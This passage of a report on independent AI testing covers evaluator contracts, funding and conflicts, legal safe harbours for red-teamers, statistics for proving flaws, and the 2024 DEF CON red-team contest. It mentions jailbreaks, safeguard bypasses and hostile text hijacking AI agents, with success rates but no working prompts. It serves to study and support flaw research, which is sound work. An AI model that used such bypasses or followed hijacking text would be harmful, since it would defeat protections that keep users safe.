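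METR says that under these terms it mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and that it had a fairly high bar for contesting them. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR attributes some of these choices to its need for good working relationships. Better contract terms would not remove that need, but requiring every redaction to be visible would leave less to the evaluator's discretion.

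Developers have good reason to want to read a report before it is published. Testers make mistakes, and a careless paragraph can reveal an unreleased product or weaken a safeguard. Developers who can't check for these problems may share less information. Yet the four companies in METR's pilot gave up the right to approve the report and still provided more direct access to non-public information than in METR's earlier evaluations. This suggests that access and editorial independence can increase together, at least when companies can still withdraw.

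Current proposals favour a limited review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends giving developers a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and should indicate whether a redaction is material to the conclusions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) goes further in its plan for licensed bodies that would assess AI systems. If a company disputed a finding, a second panel of evaluators would examine it, and unresolved issues would stay visible in the record.

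Kalkar and colleagues also propose giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The company and an oversight body would receive the full report, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits. A business using the model would learn how it performs in that business's setting. In the imagined case, a clinic could learn about the Swahili dosing errors without learning how OpenAI trained the model. But the plan relies on an oversight body that can see everything and act on it, and many of the institutions in the plan do not yet exist.

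Guidance from developers is less specific. In a report on its members' approaches to third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, expects testers to sign confidentiality agreements, follow strict rules on data and demonstrate good security before they receive access. It says developers should provide only the minimum information necessary. The Forum also asks testers to document their results thoroughly, but the report includes no right to publish them and leaves rules for sharing findings to future work.

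It does usefully distinguish between testers who confirm that a developer's own tests are sound, testers who challenge a safety claim with different methods, and testers who supply expertise for the developer's internal use. A tester has a strong case for publishing its own account if the developer intends to cite the work as independent confirmation of its safety, but a weaker case for publishing everything if it was hired to extend the internal team. The contract should therefore state which job the tester is doing.

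### Who pays the tester

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline. The company says no payment depends on the result of an assessment.

Apollo Research says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks for a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to develop as larger, established industries have. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome. Outside its evaluation contracts, it also refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. This rule makes sense because a fee for a defined job is easier to disclose and judge than general financial support.

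METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. Donations from foundations and individuals pay for most of its work. It also lists the UK AI Security Institute among its supporters and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

METR uses this free access for its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. OpenAI would count such credits as compensation, while METR does not. Both descriptions are defensible, but a reader who sees "unpaid" may not realise the developer has covered a substantial cost. A report should state the type and approximate value of any credits, and whether the tester may use them for other work.

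The main argument against donation-funded testing is that it can't grow enough. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient for a large system of assessments. The Frontier Model Forum warns that the field can't develop the necessary depth and scale without clear economic models. If even a limited audit costs several hundred thousand dollars, donors would struggle to pay for one every time a company released a major model. METR has partnered with five large developers on donated money, but its success in raising funds doesn't show that dozens of organisations could do the same.

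Someone has to pay for testing, but whether the developer should also choose the tester is still an open question. Kalkar and colleagues point to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, so a strict agency risked losing customers to a lenient one. Securities that rested on risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors relied on them. The crisis had many causes, though, and this short account doesn't measure how much of the error came from the way agencies were paid.

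AI developers currently have fewer qualified evaluators to choose from, which may make such shopping harder. But a developer who dislikes an evaluator's terms can often skip outside evaluation, an option that was not open to a bank that wanted to sell rated securities.

Kalkar and colleagues look to other industries for ways to take the developer's money without giving it control.

| Body | Who pays | What limits the payer's influence | Weakness as a model for AI |
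|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees US auditors | Public companies and securities dealers, by law | The US securities regulator oversees the board | Needs new legislation |
| UK Financial Conduct Authority's expert reviews of financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator can order a review and appoint the reviewer | The firm sometimes appoints the reviewer itself |
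| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals over removed content | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | The trust holds the members' contracts | The board depends on Meta to top up the trust |
| International Accord on safety in garment factories | Clothing brands, on a sliding scale | Fees go into collective funding | Brands join voluntarily |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and the motor industry | Separate committees evaluate projects independently of the sponsors | Needs some public money |

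For AI, they propose a compulsory fund. Developers would pay into it according to the work their systems require, and a separate administrator would choose the evaluators. A company could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict or lacked the right skills, but couldn't pick a friendlier one. The fund would pay evaluators as they completed agreed stages of the work, with nothing extra for finding more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block.

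A compulsory fund addresses the credit-rating problem better than unpaid work or a voluntary pool. The Tech Policy Press article suggests that AI companies pool their money and that the Frontier Model Forum convene its founding members to start the fund. A voluntary pool could start sooner, but companies could stop contributing when they disliked the results. A compulsory fund requires legislation and a capable administrator. Some of its proponents also work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have a stake in the outcome. Until such a fund exists, testers have to manage conflicts of interest through their contracts and their own policies.

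### Conflicts that remain after payment

An evaluator who takes no fee may still own shares in the company. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, whose current version dates from December 2025, bars people from evaluating a company if they or an immediate family member hold direct equity in it, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Apollo Research's published norm excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company, which could cover more than shares, but it does not mention relatives. A contract can combine the two rules.

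Evaluators helped to write AEF-1, and METR mentions its own contribution on its *Careers* page. The Frontier Model Forum's report describes practices among the companies that grant access. It gives much more detail about the methods and security expected of assessors than about who should fund them, which it leaves open. Each group has concentrated on the risks it knows well, so neither document is enough by itself to base a contract on.

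Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. US law restricts financial auditors in a similar way, because the prospect of lucrative consulting work can weaken an audit. A tester may recommend a repair in its report, but problems arise when it hopes the developer will pay it to make the repair, or when it later has to judge its own work.

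Social ties are harder to regulate. Evaluators and company staff often know one another and think about AI risk in similar ways, which can narrow what the evaluators look for. Disclosing these ties helps a little, but adding people from other fields to the team may help more. In the imagined case, a Swahili-speaking paediatrician would also improve the test.

### Terms to settle before testing starts

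The tester has the most bargaining power before it has spent weeks on the work, and while the developer still wants the tester's name on the evaluation. Both sides should agree in writing on the following points.

1. **Purpose and ownership.** State whether the tester will confirm the developer's work, challenge it by other methods or supplement the internal team. Record who owns the results, and let the tester keep and reuse its methods.
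2. **Confidential information.** List the secrets by type. Keep the existence, frequency and severity of a flaw off the list, and allow publication of results from released versions. Decide what happens to a result from a checkpoint if the released model shows the same behaviour.
3. **Early warnings.** Name the other developers, coordinators and government bodies that the tester may alert, how much it may tell them and how soon. Bounty programmes often come with their own nondisclosure terms, so check that these don't cancel the permission.
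4. **Review of the text.** Set a deadline and limit the grounds for objections. Give the tester the final decision on disputed facts, and specify that silence from the developer permits publication.
5. **Redactions.** Require a visible mark wherever the developer removes something, and let the tester tell readers if the removal affects a conclusion.
6. **Time limits.** Fix the date on which confidentiality begins and ends for each kind of information, including the tester's own discoveries. Have the developer identify trade secrets in writing when it hands them over.
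7. **Withdrawal.** Let the tester disclose that an evaluation began and that the developer ended it. Agree on what happens to findings the tester has already made.
8. **Payment.** Tie fees to completed work, whatever the result. Record credits as well as money, and set aside enough for a retest.
9. **Conflicts of interest.** Ask staff to declare shares, family interests and other work for the developer. Exclude people where necessary, and agree on what the report will disclose.
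10. **Legal demands.** Allow disclosures that a court or law requires. Agree on how the tester will notify the developer, and whether the tester may answer a government's voluntary request.
11. **The contract itself.** Permit the tester to publish the terms on access, payment and review. Under OpenAI's supplier terms these are confidential by default, so a tester who wants readers to judge its independence has to ask for this permission in advance.

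## Testing without a contract: legal risk and safe harbours

A researcher who tests a public AI product without asking the developer hasn't signed a nondisclosure agreement and doesn't need anyone's approval to publish. But anyone who opens an account accepts the developer's terms of service, which usually forbid some of what testers do. Laws against hacking and copyright piracy may also apply. Most of the writing on these risks concerns US law, which governs many of the largest developers.

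### What an uninvited researcher risks

Suppose a researcher repeats the Swahili painkiller test on a public chatbot. Typing fifty questions by hand probably breaks no rule, but sending thousands from a script might, because terms of service often prohibit "automatic data collection". Cohen and Sherrets say in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that this clause can deter researchers. Both work for HackerOne, which runs bounty and disclosure programmes for other companies. Getting the chatbot to ignore its safeguards usually breaks the usage policy, the developer's list of forbidden uses, even if the researcher only wants to report the result. The developer can then close the researcher's account or sue.

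*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended Reid Southen, an artist and one of the paper's authors, without warning or explanation while he was investigating what he called its "visual plagiarism problem". Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and blanket bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. The paper withholds details of most other cases to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't tell how common suspensions were.

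A suspension also cuts researchers off from the model for all their other projects. According to the paper, some researchers therefore choose tamer subjects or share findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The paper notes that it doesn't cover people who gave up such research, so it may understate the deterrent effect.

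The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a US anti-hacking law, allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed the authorisation they have. How it applies to adversarial prompts is a complicated question. OpenAI made a related argument when it sought to dismiss the New York Times' lawsuit against it, alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

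Many violations of the CFAA are also crimes. In 2022 the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". A study of biased medical advice, for example, may not count as security research. The policy also does not stop companies from suing researchers.

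Some tests are illegal even if the developer permits them. In some jurisdictions, red-teamers can commit a crime by knowingly prompting a model for certain kinds of content, particularly images and video, and only a government can remove that risk.

### The copyright exemption that researchers didn't get

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) makes it unlawful to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Computer programs are copyrighted works, so a researcher who gets around a login system, or perhaps a model's safeguards, could face a claim. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office.

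In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), the petitioners wanted to study biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing outputs, and argued that section 1201 stopped them from circumventing safeguards such as account authentication. Opponents replied that the proposed wording was broad enough to cover Blu-ray players, that the petitioners hadn't shown which protections they needed to circumvent, and that the request was premature.

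The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that advises on these exemptions, supported the request. It thought that section 1201 would not apply to most of the proposed research but that some prompts might count as circumvention. It also believed the academics who said the law had a chilling effect on their work.

The Register accepted that the research was important but concluded that the harm came from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption would not change. This reasoning is fair for account bans, since a company could still close a researcher's account, but it does less to address the fear of a lawsuit. The refusal also did not establish that adversarial prompting is lawful. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright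 Office, who says the decision was not a judgement on the research, which "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Librarian urged Congress to address the issue.

The Librarian of Congress did renew an existing exemption for security research. Among other conditions, researchers must either have lawfully acquired the device they test or have authorisation from the system's owner or operator. This requirement is easier to meet for a phone the researcher owns than for a chatbot on the developer's servers, and NTIA wanted to drop it for AI research.

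Petitions for the next round were due by 24 August 2026, and the U.S. Copyright Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking on 28 October. Researchers can submit written evidence on the proposed exemptions. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030, so a new one for AI research would probably not help anyone before October 2027.

### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Where no exemption exists, developers can promise not to enforce their rights. Longpre and colleagues proposed two such promises in 2024. One was a legal safe harbour, under which the developer would not sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure policy. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no DMCA claim over circumvention, and waive any conflicting terms of service for that research only. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that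 the research was in good faith.

A researcher with this protection could still lose their account, so the technical safe harbour covers suspensions. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research. It would also run an access programme with independent review, hear appeals and reinstate researchers it had wrongly suspended. It could not restrict research just because the results might hurt the company.

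In return, researchers would test only the systems in scope, report flaws promptly and observe an embargo, usually 90 days. They would avoid disrupting systems or harming users. Anyone who came across other people's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

The most important condition is who decides what counts as good faith. When the proposal appeared, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision, so a researcher could follow every rule and still depend on the company's goodwill. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to some model safety research after reading an early draft, though the proposal still described the scope as ambiguous. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that no major developer of foundation models had comprehensive protections for outside evaluation. Its six authors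 had all worked on the 2024 proposal.

A wider group wrote the model language published in March 2025. As Longpre and Appel summarise it, a developer should not take legal action without evidence that the researcher broke its rules of engagement. This should make it harder to threaten a suit on suspicion alone. They also want disclosure policies to cover safety and trustworthiness as well as security, and a way to submit reports anonymously.

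### What companies have adopted

In January 2026, HackerOne announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms and support researchers if third parties bring claims. The safe harbour covers research on unintended outputs and on ways around a model's safeguards, which ordinary security policies often leave out.

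Under the guidance in HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, companies also should not have sole discretion to decide whether a researcher acted in good faith. If the two sides disagree, they should look to common best practice. A company can't withdraw the protection retroactively. However, the guidance does not specify who would settle a dispute, and the list of commitments in the announcement does not include reinstating suspended accounts. The text is therefore closer to the legal safe harbour of 2024 than to the technical one.

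The safe harbour text applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. A travel agency that builds a chatbot on another company's model can authorise tests of its chatbot, but it can't stop the model's developer from objecting. Adopting the text doesn't widen the scope of a company's programme, so researchers still have to check which products it covers.

Other companies have written their own terms, mostly for security research. The table compares HackerOne's two texts with those of IBM (2025), GitHub and Anthropic. CyberScoop is the source for Anthropic's policy.

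| Text | What it covers | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| HackerOne, AI research | Model behaviour, unintended outputs, safety bypasses, robustness | Companies have to opt in |
| HackerOne, "Gold Standard" | Security research on websites, software and infrastructure | On by default for new programmes, but written for conventional systems |
| IBM | Good-faith testing for security flaws | Researchers must also aim to avoid harm to IBM |
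| GitHub | Accidental or good-faith breaches of its bounty policy | Limited exemption from its other site policies |
| Anthropic, disclosure policy | Tests whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability | Only the minimum needed to prove the flaw; no disclosure to others without notice from the company |

IBM's definition of good-faith research closely follows the Justice Department's, but it adds harm to IBM to the department's list of harm to individuals and the public. A hostile reader could stretch "harm to IBM" to include bad publicity. GitHub shares researchers' identities with third parties only if the researchers agree in writing. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing, but researchers may have to wait before warning other developers whose models could have the same flaw.

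### How common these protections are

Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the wider industry in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They took 264 companies from lists of AI products by Gartner, a market research firm, and searched bounty platforms, the web and each company's site for a way to report vulnerabilities. They found 168 policies and sorted their contents into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. For the 48 companies that mentioned AI flaws, they coded 422 passages of text and traced earlier versions of the policies. Two of the researchers independently coded the same 100 passages and largely agreed.

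They divided the companies into three classes. The shares below follow from the paper's counts (it gives the proactive class as 16%).

| Class | Companies | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 (17%) | 9 actively encourage AI reports, 29 add AI to an ordinary policy, and 8 send AI reports to a separate channel without rewards |
| Silent | 115 (44%) | 66 have policies that don't mention AI, and 49 use a bounty platform whose forms accept AI reports |
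| Restrictive | 103 (39%) | 96 have no reporting channel, and 7 refuse AI reports |

Most of the companies labelled "restrictive" have nowhere to send a report, which doesn't necessarily mean they are hostile to testers. A company may also fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them, as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did with one that let an attacker run code through its AI agent.

About two-thirds of the policies that mention AI contain a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others. In total, roughly 54 companies, a fifth of the sample, have one. This includes safe harbours of any kind, so fewer will protect research on a model's behaviour. Among the policies that take a position on jailbreaks, three accept reports and eight exclude them. For hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), one accepts reports and six do not. The policies favour conventional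 security, though the numbers are small. All nine that mention unauthorised access to data accept reports about it.

Piao and colleagues compared the policies with about 320 incidents involving these companies in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. Several large companies give considerable attention to model theft and to inputs designed to fool a model, which together made up less than 10% of the incidents.

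Some of this mismatch arises because the database relies heavily on media reports and public submissions, so it is likely to miss security flaws that companies fix quietly. The comparison does show that companies' disclosure policies often don't cover research on publicly reported problems, such as biased or false answers. It can't show that companies have the wrong priorities or that content problems cause more harm.

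### Could attackers use a safe harbour?

Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon could claim, once caught, to be a researcher. A researcher's request and an attacker's may look the same in a developer's logs, and good faith depends partly on what the person meant to do with the answer. A developer that had promised not to penalise researchers might therefore hesitate to ban an attacker.

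Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on conduct, which a court or reviewer can examine afterwards. Someone who kept a flaw secret to exploit it, or continued downloading other people's records, would break the rules and lose the protection. The company's promise also does not change criminal law. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because the developer gives up only its claims against people who can show that they followed the rules.

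Protecting researchers from account bans is harder because developers need to act quickly against misuse, often before they know who is behind an account, and a later investigation can't take back dangerous instructions that the model has already given. The 2024 paper offers prior registration as one solution. A university or nonprofit would vet researchers, give them traceable access to the model, and take responsibility for any misuse. The University of Michigan already acts as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. Alternatively, the developer could suspend suspicious accounts as usual but let independent reviewers hear appeals.

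Registration gives the developer more assurance, but it also lets the developer limit who does research by accepting only a few partner institutions. It also doesn't help a user who finds a flaw by accident. An appeal can help that user, although the research stops while the reviewers decide. It would make sense to require registration for tests that seek dangerous instructions and rely on appeals for most other work, such as the Swahili test.

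### Lowering the risk before and during a test

None of these steps replaces advice from a lawyer who knows the researcher's jurisdiction.

1. Read the terms of service, usage policy and disclosure policy, and save dated copies. Companies change them often: Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes at 46 vendors between 2018 and 2025.
2. Identify every company whose system the test will touch, and check whether each one's safe harbour covers the product *and* the type of flaw. A security safe harbour may not cover a study of bias.
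3. Ask the developer in writing about anything borderline before doing it, as HackerOne advises. Keep the reply.
4. Consider a model with downloadable weights if it can answer the question. There is no account to lose, but the licence still applies, and the result may not hold for a commercial product.
5. Back up research data held in the account, and don't open new accounts to get around a suspension.
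6. Use test accounts and invented personal details. Stop once there is enough evidence to prove the flaw, and if real people's data appears, report it at once and delete all copies.
7. Don't prompt for content that is illegal to create or possess. Find a partner with legal authority to do that work, or leave it alone.
8. Keep a log of the purpose, dates, methods and reasons for stopping. If the developer later questions the researcher's good faith, this will be the best evidence.
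9. Report promptly, and never make the report conditional on payment. HackerOne's safe harbours exclude research for extortion.
10. If the developer suspends the account, appeal in writing with the log and the saved policies. A university or other institution may be able to take up the case.

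## Proving a flaw and writing the report

The amount of evidence needed to prove a flaw depends on the kind of flaw. Sometimes one output is enough, as when a chatbot reveals a real patient's medical record. The harm has already happened, and repeating the test would add to it. But most flaws in AI systems are a matter of how often something goes wrong, and testers can learn little about that from a single output.

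### From a bad output to a demonstrated flaw

Suppose a developer promises in its documentation that its assistant will answer in the language of the question in at least 98% of replies, for every supported language. A tester who asks a question in Portuguese and gets an answer in English may have found nothing new. A model that fails 2% of the time has an 87% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, so a tester who keeps trying will probably see a failure that the developer has already disclosed.

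The same doubt can arise after real harm. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) discuss two incidents in which lawyers filed court briefs containing case law that language models had invented. The researchers ask whether such harms are an expected result of a known failure rate or a sign of a deeper problem that needs disclosure, and the briefs alone are not enough to tell.

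To show that the developer's promise is false, the tester needs a stated policy, a defined set of inputs, a fixed version of the system, repeated runs and a rule for scoring them.

In the example, the policy is the 2% promise. If the developer had written that the assistant "usually" replies in the right language, a tester would have nothing definite to disprove. If it had written "always", one verified failure would disprove the claim, though the developer still wouldn't know how serious the problem was. McGregor and colleagues argue that nobody can show a violation of a system's intended behaviour unless the developer has stated what it intended. Unfortunately, this makes it hard to fault a developer who promises little. The FLARE-AI paper by Longpre and colleagues also includes implicit policies in its definition of a flaw, so a tester can appeal to what any user would reasonably expect.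 But a developer can dispute such an expectation more easily than a policy it wrote.

The tester draws 200 questions at random from a public library's archive of several thousand enquiries in Portuguese and gives each one to the assistant once, in a new conversation. The tester leaves out the question that produced the original screenshot, since it came to the tester's attention only because the assistant failed on it. The tester also decides on 200 before starting, because testing until the failure rate looks bad and then stopping tends to overstate it.

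The tester records the exact version of the model, how they accessed it (website, app or API), any standing instructions, and settings such as temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. If the developer updates the model during testing, the results from before and after the update belong to separate tests.

The testers also set the scoring rule before they see the results. Here, a reply fails if most of its sentences are in a language other than Portuguese, not counting names and quoted titles. Without that exception, two honest readers could disagree about a reply that lists five English novels. Two Portuguese speakers each mark all 200 replies without seeing the other's marks.

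### Fourteen failures in 200 runs

The assistant breaks the rule in 14 of the 200 conversations, a rate of 7%. Another 200 questions would probably give a slightly different rate, so the tester also reports a 95% confidence interval. If many testers repeated the test, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The Wilson interval suits results that are either pass or fail. It contains every true rate that could plausibly have produced the observed count. If p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 (the value for 95% confidence), the two ends of the interval are:

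(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p at 0.07 and n at 200, the interval is centered on 7.8% and extends 3.6 percentage points each way, from about 4.2% to 11.4%.

The documented 2% is well below the lower end of the interval. A model that failed 2% of the time would produce about four failures in 200 runs, and would produce 14 or more in fewer than one test in 10,000. The tester can conclude that the documented rate is wrong for these questions and this version, although the true rate could be 5% or 10% rather than exactly 7%. A shorter test with two failures in 30 runs would have found nearly the same rate, but it would not have ruled out 2%, because its interval runs from 1.8% to 21%.

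Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 14 failures in 200, it gives 3.5% to 10.5%, and the conclusion is the same. But *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) points out that this interval shrinks towards zero width as the observed rate approaches 0 or 100%, which wrongly suggests certainty. If a behaviour appears in 30 of 30 runs, the simple formula gives exactly 100% with no margin. The Wilson interval gives 88.6% to 100%, the range *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how several models handled one scenario, reports for such results.

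*Not the Same Protector* also warns against using its intervals to draw conclusions about the models in other scenarios, because the study used only one. The language test is similarly limited to questions that people send to a library, and the assistant might do better or worse with questions about computer code. The wording of the promise also matters, because if the developer had promised 2% as an average over all languages, a rate of 7% in Portuguese could be consistent with it. A tester should quote the promise exactly and test the same thing that the developer measured.

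### When the runs are not independent

The Wilson calculation assumes the runs are independent, meaning the result of one run doesn't help predict the result of another. Repeating a prompt can break this assumption.

Suppose the tester had asked 20 questions ten times each. There are still 14 failures in 200 runs, but nine come from one question, five from another, and none from the other 18. Runs of the same question tend to give the same result, so these 200 runs contain far less information than 200 independent runs would. A rough correction, based on how much the failure rate varies between questions, treats them as about 26 independent runs. The interval then widens to between about 1.8% and 23%. Because that includes 2%, the tester has not disproved the promise.

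The difference can be even larger in real experiments. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) tests how models reason in strategic games, with repeated trials that share a prompt, a game and a history of earlier moves. The paper reports both Wilson intervals and intervals from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups of trials at random and measures how much the result changes. The bootstrap intervals were wider by a median factor of 4.1 for individual models, and by 7.6 for the models combined.

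However, a bootstrap interval may be unreliable for a test of 20 questions. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items because they were often badly calibrated in simulations. It is safer to ask more questions, once each.

Repeating the same question is still useful for the developer's engineers. If a question fails nine times out of ten, they can easily reproduce the flaw, while the 200 separate questions show how widespread it is. A good report can include both, as long as it lists the counts separately.

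### When another model does the scoring

Two people can grade 200 short replies in a day. For larger tests, researchers often use a second model as a judge, but a judge that seems accurate can still produce a false finding.

Suppose the judge catches every real failure but also marks 5% of correct replies as failures. If the assistant fails 2% of the time, 200 runs contain about four real failures, and the judge wrongly marks about ten of the other 196 replies. The total is about 14, the same number that seemed to show the developer had broken its promise. The tester would be wrongly accusing the developer, even though the judge agreed with human readers about 95% of the time.

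Arawjo finds that reporting how well a judge agrees with people, as researchers commonly do, is not enough to defend the judge. In simulations, statistical tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, this risk was highest when the judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. The risk remained for pass-or-fail scores.

The proposed remedy is prediction-powered inference. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the analyst estimates the judge's bias from the differences between their labels and the judge's. The analyst then corrects the overall result and widens the interval to account for uncertainty in that estimate. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, does this automatically but reports statistics only when there are at least 15 human labels. For most flaw reports it is simpler to have people read every output the judge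 marked as a failure, plus a random sample of the passes.

### Standards that recipients set

The developer receiving a report may set its own standard for reproducibility. In its Safety Bug Bounty programme, OpenAI accepts reports that hostile text can hijack a user's AI agent only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. The attack on ChatGPT Agent that CAISI reported in 2025 worked in about half of attempts, so it would have been a borderline case.

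This threshold concerns how reliably an attack works, not how strong the evidence is. A hijacking that worked 7% of the time would fall short even if the tester had run it ten thousand times, though 7% could be enough for an attacker who can freely retry. Testers with a success rate near the threshold should aim for a margin above it. An attack that succeeds in 16 of 30 runs has a 53% success rate, but the lower end of its confidence interval is 36%, so the developer may well get less than half when it repeats the test. With 21 successes in 30, the lower end is just above 50%.

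### The 2024 DEF CON exercise

In August 2024, hundreds of hackers tried to meet a standard of proof like the one above at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, which organises AI events there, had run a contest in 2023 for single examples of models behaving badly. For its second contest, Generative Red Team 2, it asked for real evaluations and written reports. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this contest "less flashy and more procedural".

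The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with WildGuard, a separate model that screens for harmful requests and replies. The organisers wrote documentation with unachievable claims to give participants something to disprove. A panel of staff from the Allen Institute and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, acted as the vendor. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 flaw reports, and the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund.

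Participants had to show behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope. The panel judged reports on significance (whether the problem matters), evidence (whether the data support the claim) and consistency (whether the behaviour violates the documentation). Under AI Village's rubric, judges who were too busy to write a full reply could send back the three grades as a short code.

McGregor and colleagues, who include members of the panel, compare judging a report to a small peer review. The panel made quick checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed them. It returned most reports at the first stage. The panel most often rejected a report because it gave one more instance of a known kind of failure without showing anything systematic.

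The panel changed its rules during the first day of judging, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. After half a day, it raised the bounty tenfold, to $500, for reports that showed a need to change the model's documentation. It also added a $50 award for a single prompt that produced a violation. Participants could mass-produce these jailbreaks, so at the end of the day the panel stopped paying for single ones and required a jailbreak to demonstrate a more general failure.

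One security engineer objected when the panel refused his single prompts, and again when it excluded single jailbreaks. After several conversations with the judges, he produced more systematic evidence. He won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and earned $2,350 in all. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that companies seek reports of systematic flaws but keep a limited reward for single examples. Their recommendation is plausible, though it rests largely on one person's story.

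Another participant, with a background in policy research, noticed that the documentation could be read as supporting the use of OLMo for legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, and some of it was wrong or invented. The panel amended the documentation to rule out this use, so the behavior no longer counted as a flaw, although the model still behaved the same way. McGregor and colleagues say that the amendment substantially reduces the chance that responsible users will repeat the lawyers' mistakes, but they did not measure this, and any reduction depends on users reading the documentation.

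The vendor's setup caused some of the difficulty. While judging reports, the panel discovered that WildGuard was configured more permissively than the panel had expected. When the filter spotted a harmful request, it sent the request back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, rather than blocking the reply, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. Many of the participants' reports were really about this arrangement, which they couldn't see. A report on "the model" may therefore describe a fault in how the vendor connected two models, and the tester may have no way of knowing.

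The panel also had difficulty judging harm. The right response sometimes depended on why the user was asking, and some content that is illegal or taboo in one culture is acceptable in another. The panel needed lawyers for some reports and had to look up whether certain chemical formulas described dangerous substances. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a vendor that cannot judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use.

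The contest software recorded every prompt and output, which made it hard for participants to report only the failures. In several cases, spot checks showed that a participant's data contradicted their report. The automatic scorers provided caused more confusion than they resolved. According to the paper, the most valuable missing tool was a way for participants to label outputs by hand.

McGregor and colleagues also say the event would have failed without face-to-face help for participants. A company that receives reports through a website can't easily offer that, so the design of its form matters more.

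### The fields of a flaw report

In the standard template that Longpre and Appel presented in March 2025, testers describe the system, the behaviour and the steps to reproduce it. For flaws in a model's outputs, they also report how often the flaw occurs. They include timestamps, the policies that the flaw violates and tags to help the developer set priorities.

The template led to FLARE-AI, a free online form. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre released it as a demonstration on 1 July 2026 (*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, 2026). Reporters must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30. The table lists the required fields and the most useful optional ones, with the question each answers for the recipient.

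| Field | The recipient's question | In FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Who sent this? | Required |
| System | Which model, version and product is it about? | Required |
| Timestamp | When did it happen, and what was running then? | Required |
| Classification | Has anyone been harmed, and could an attacker use this? | Required |
| Description | What did the system do? | Required |
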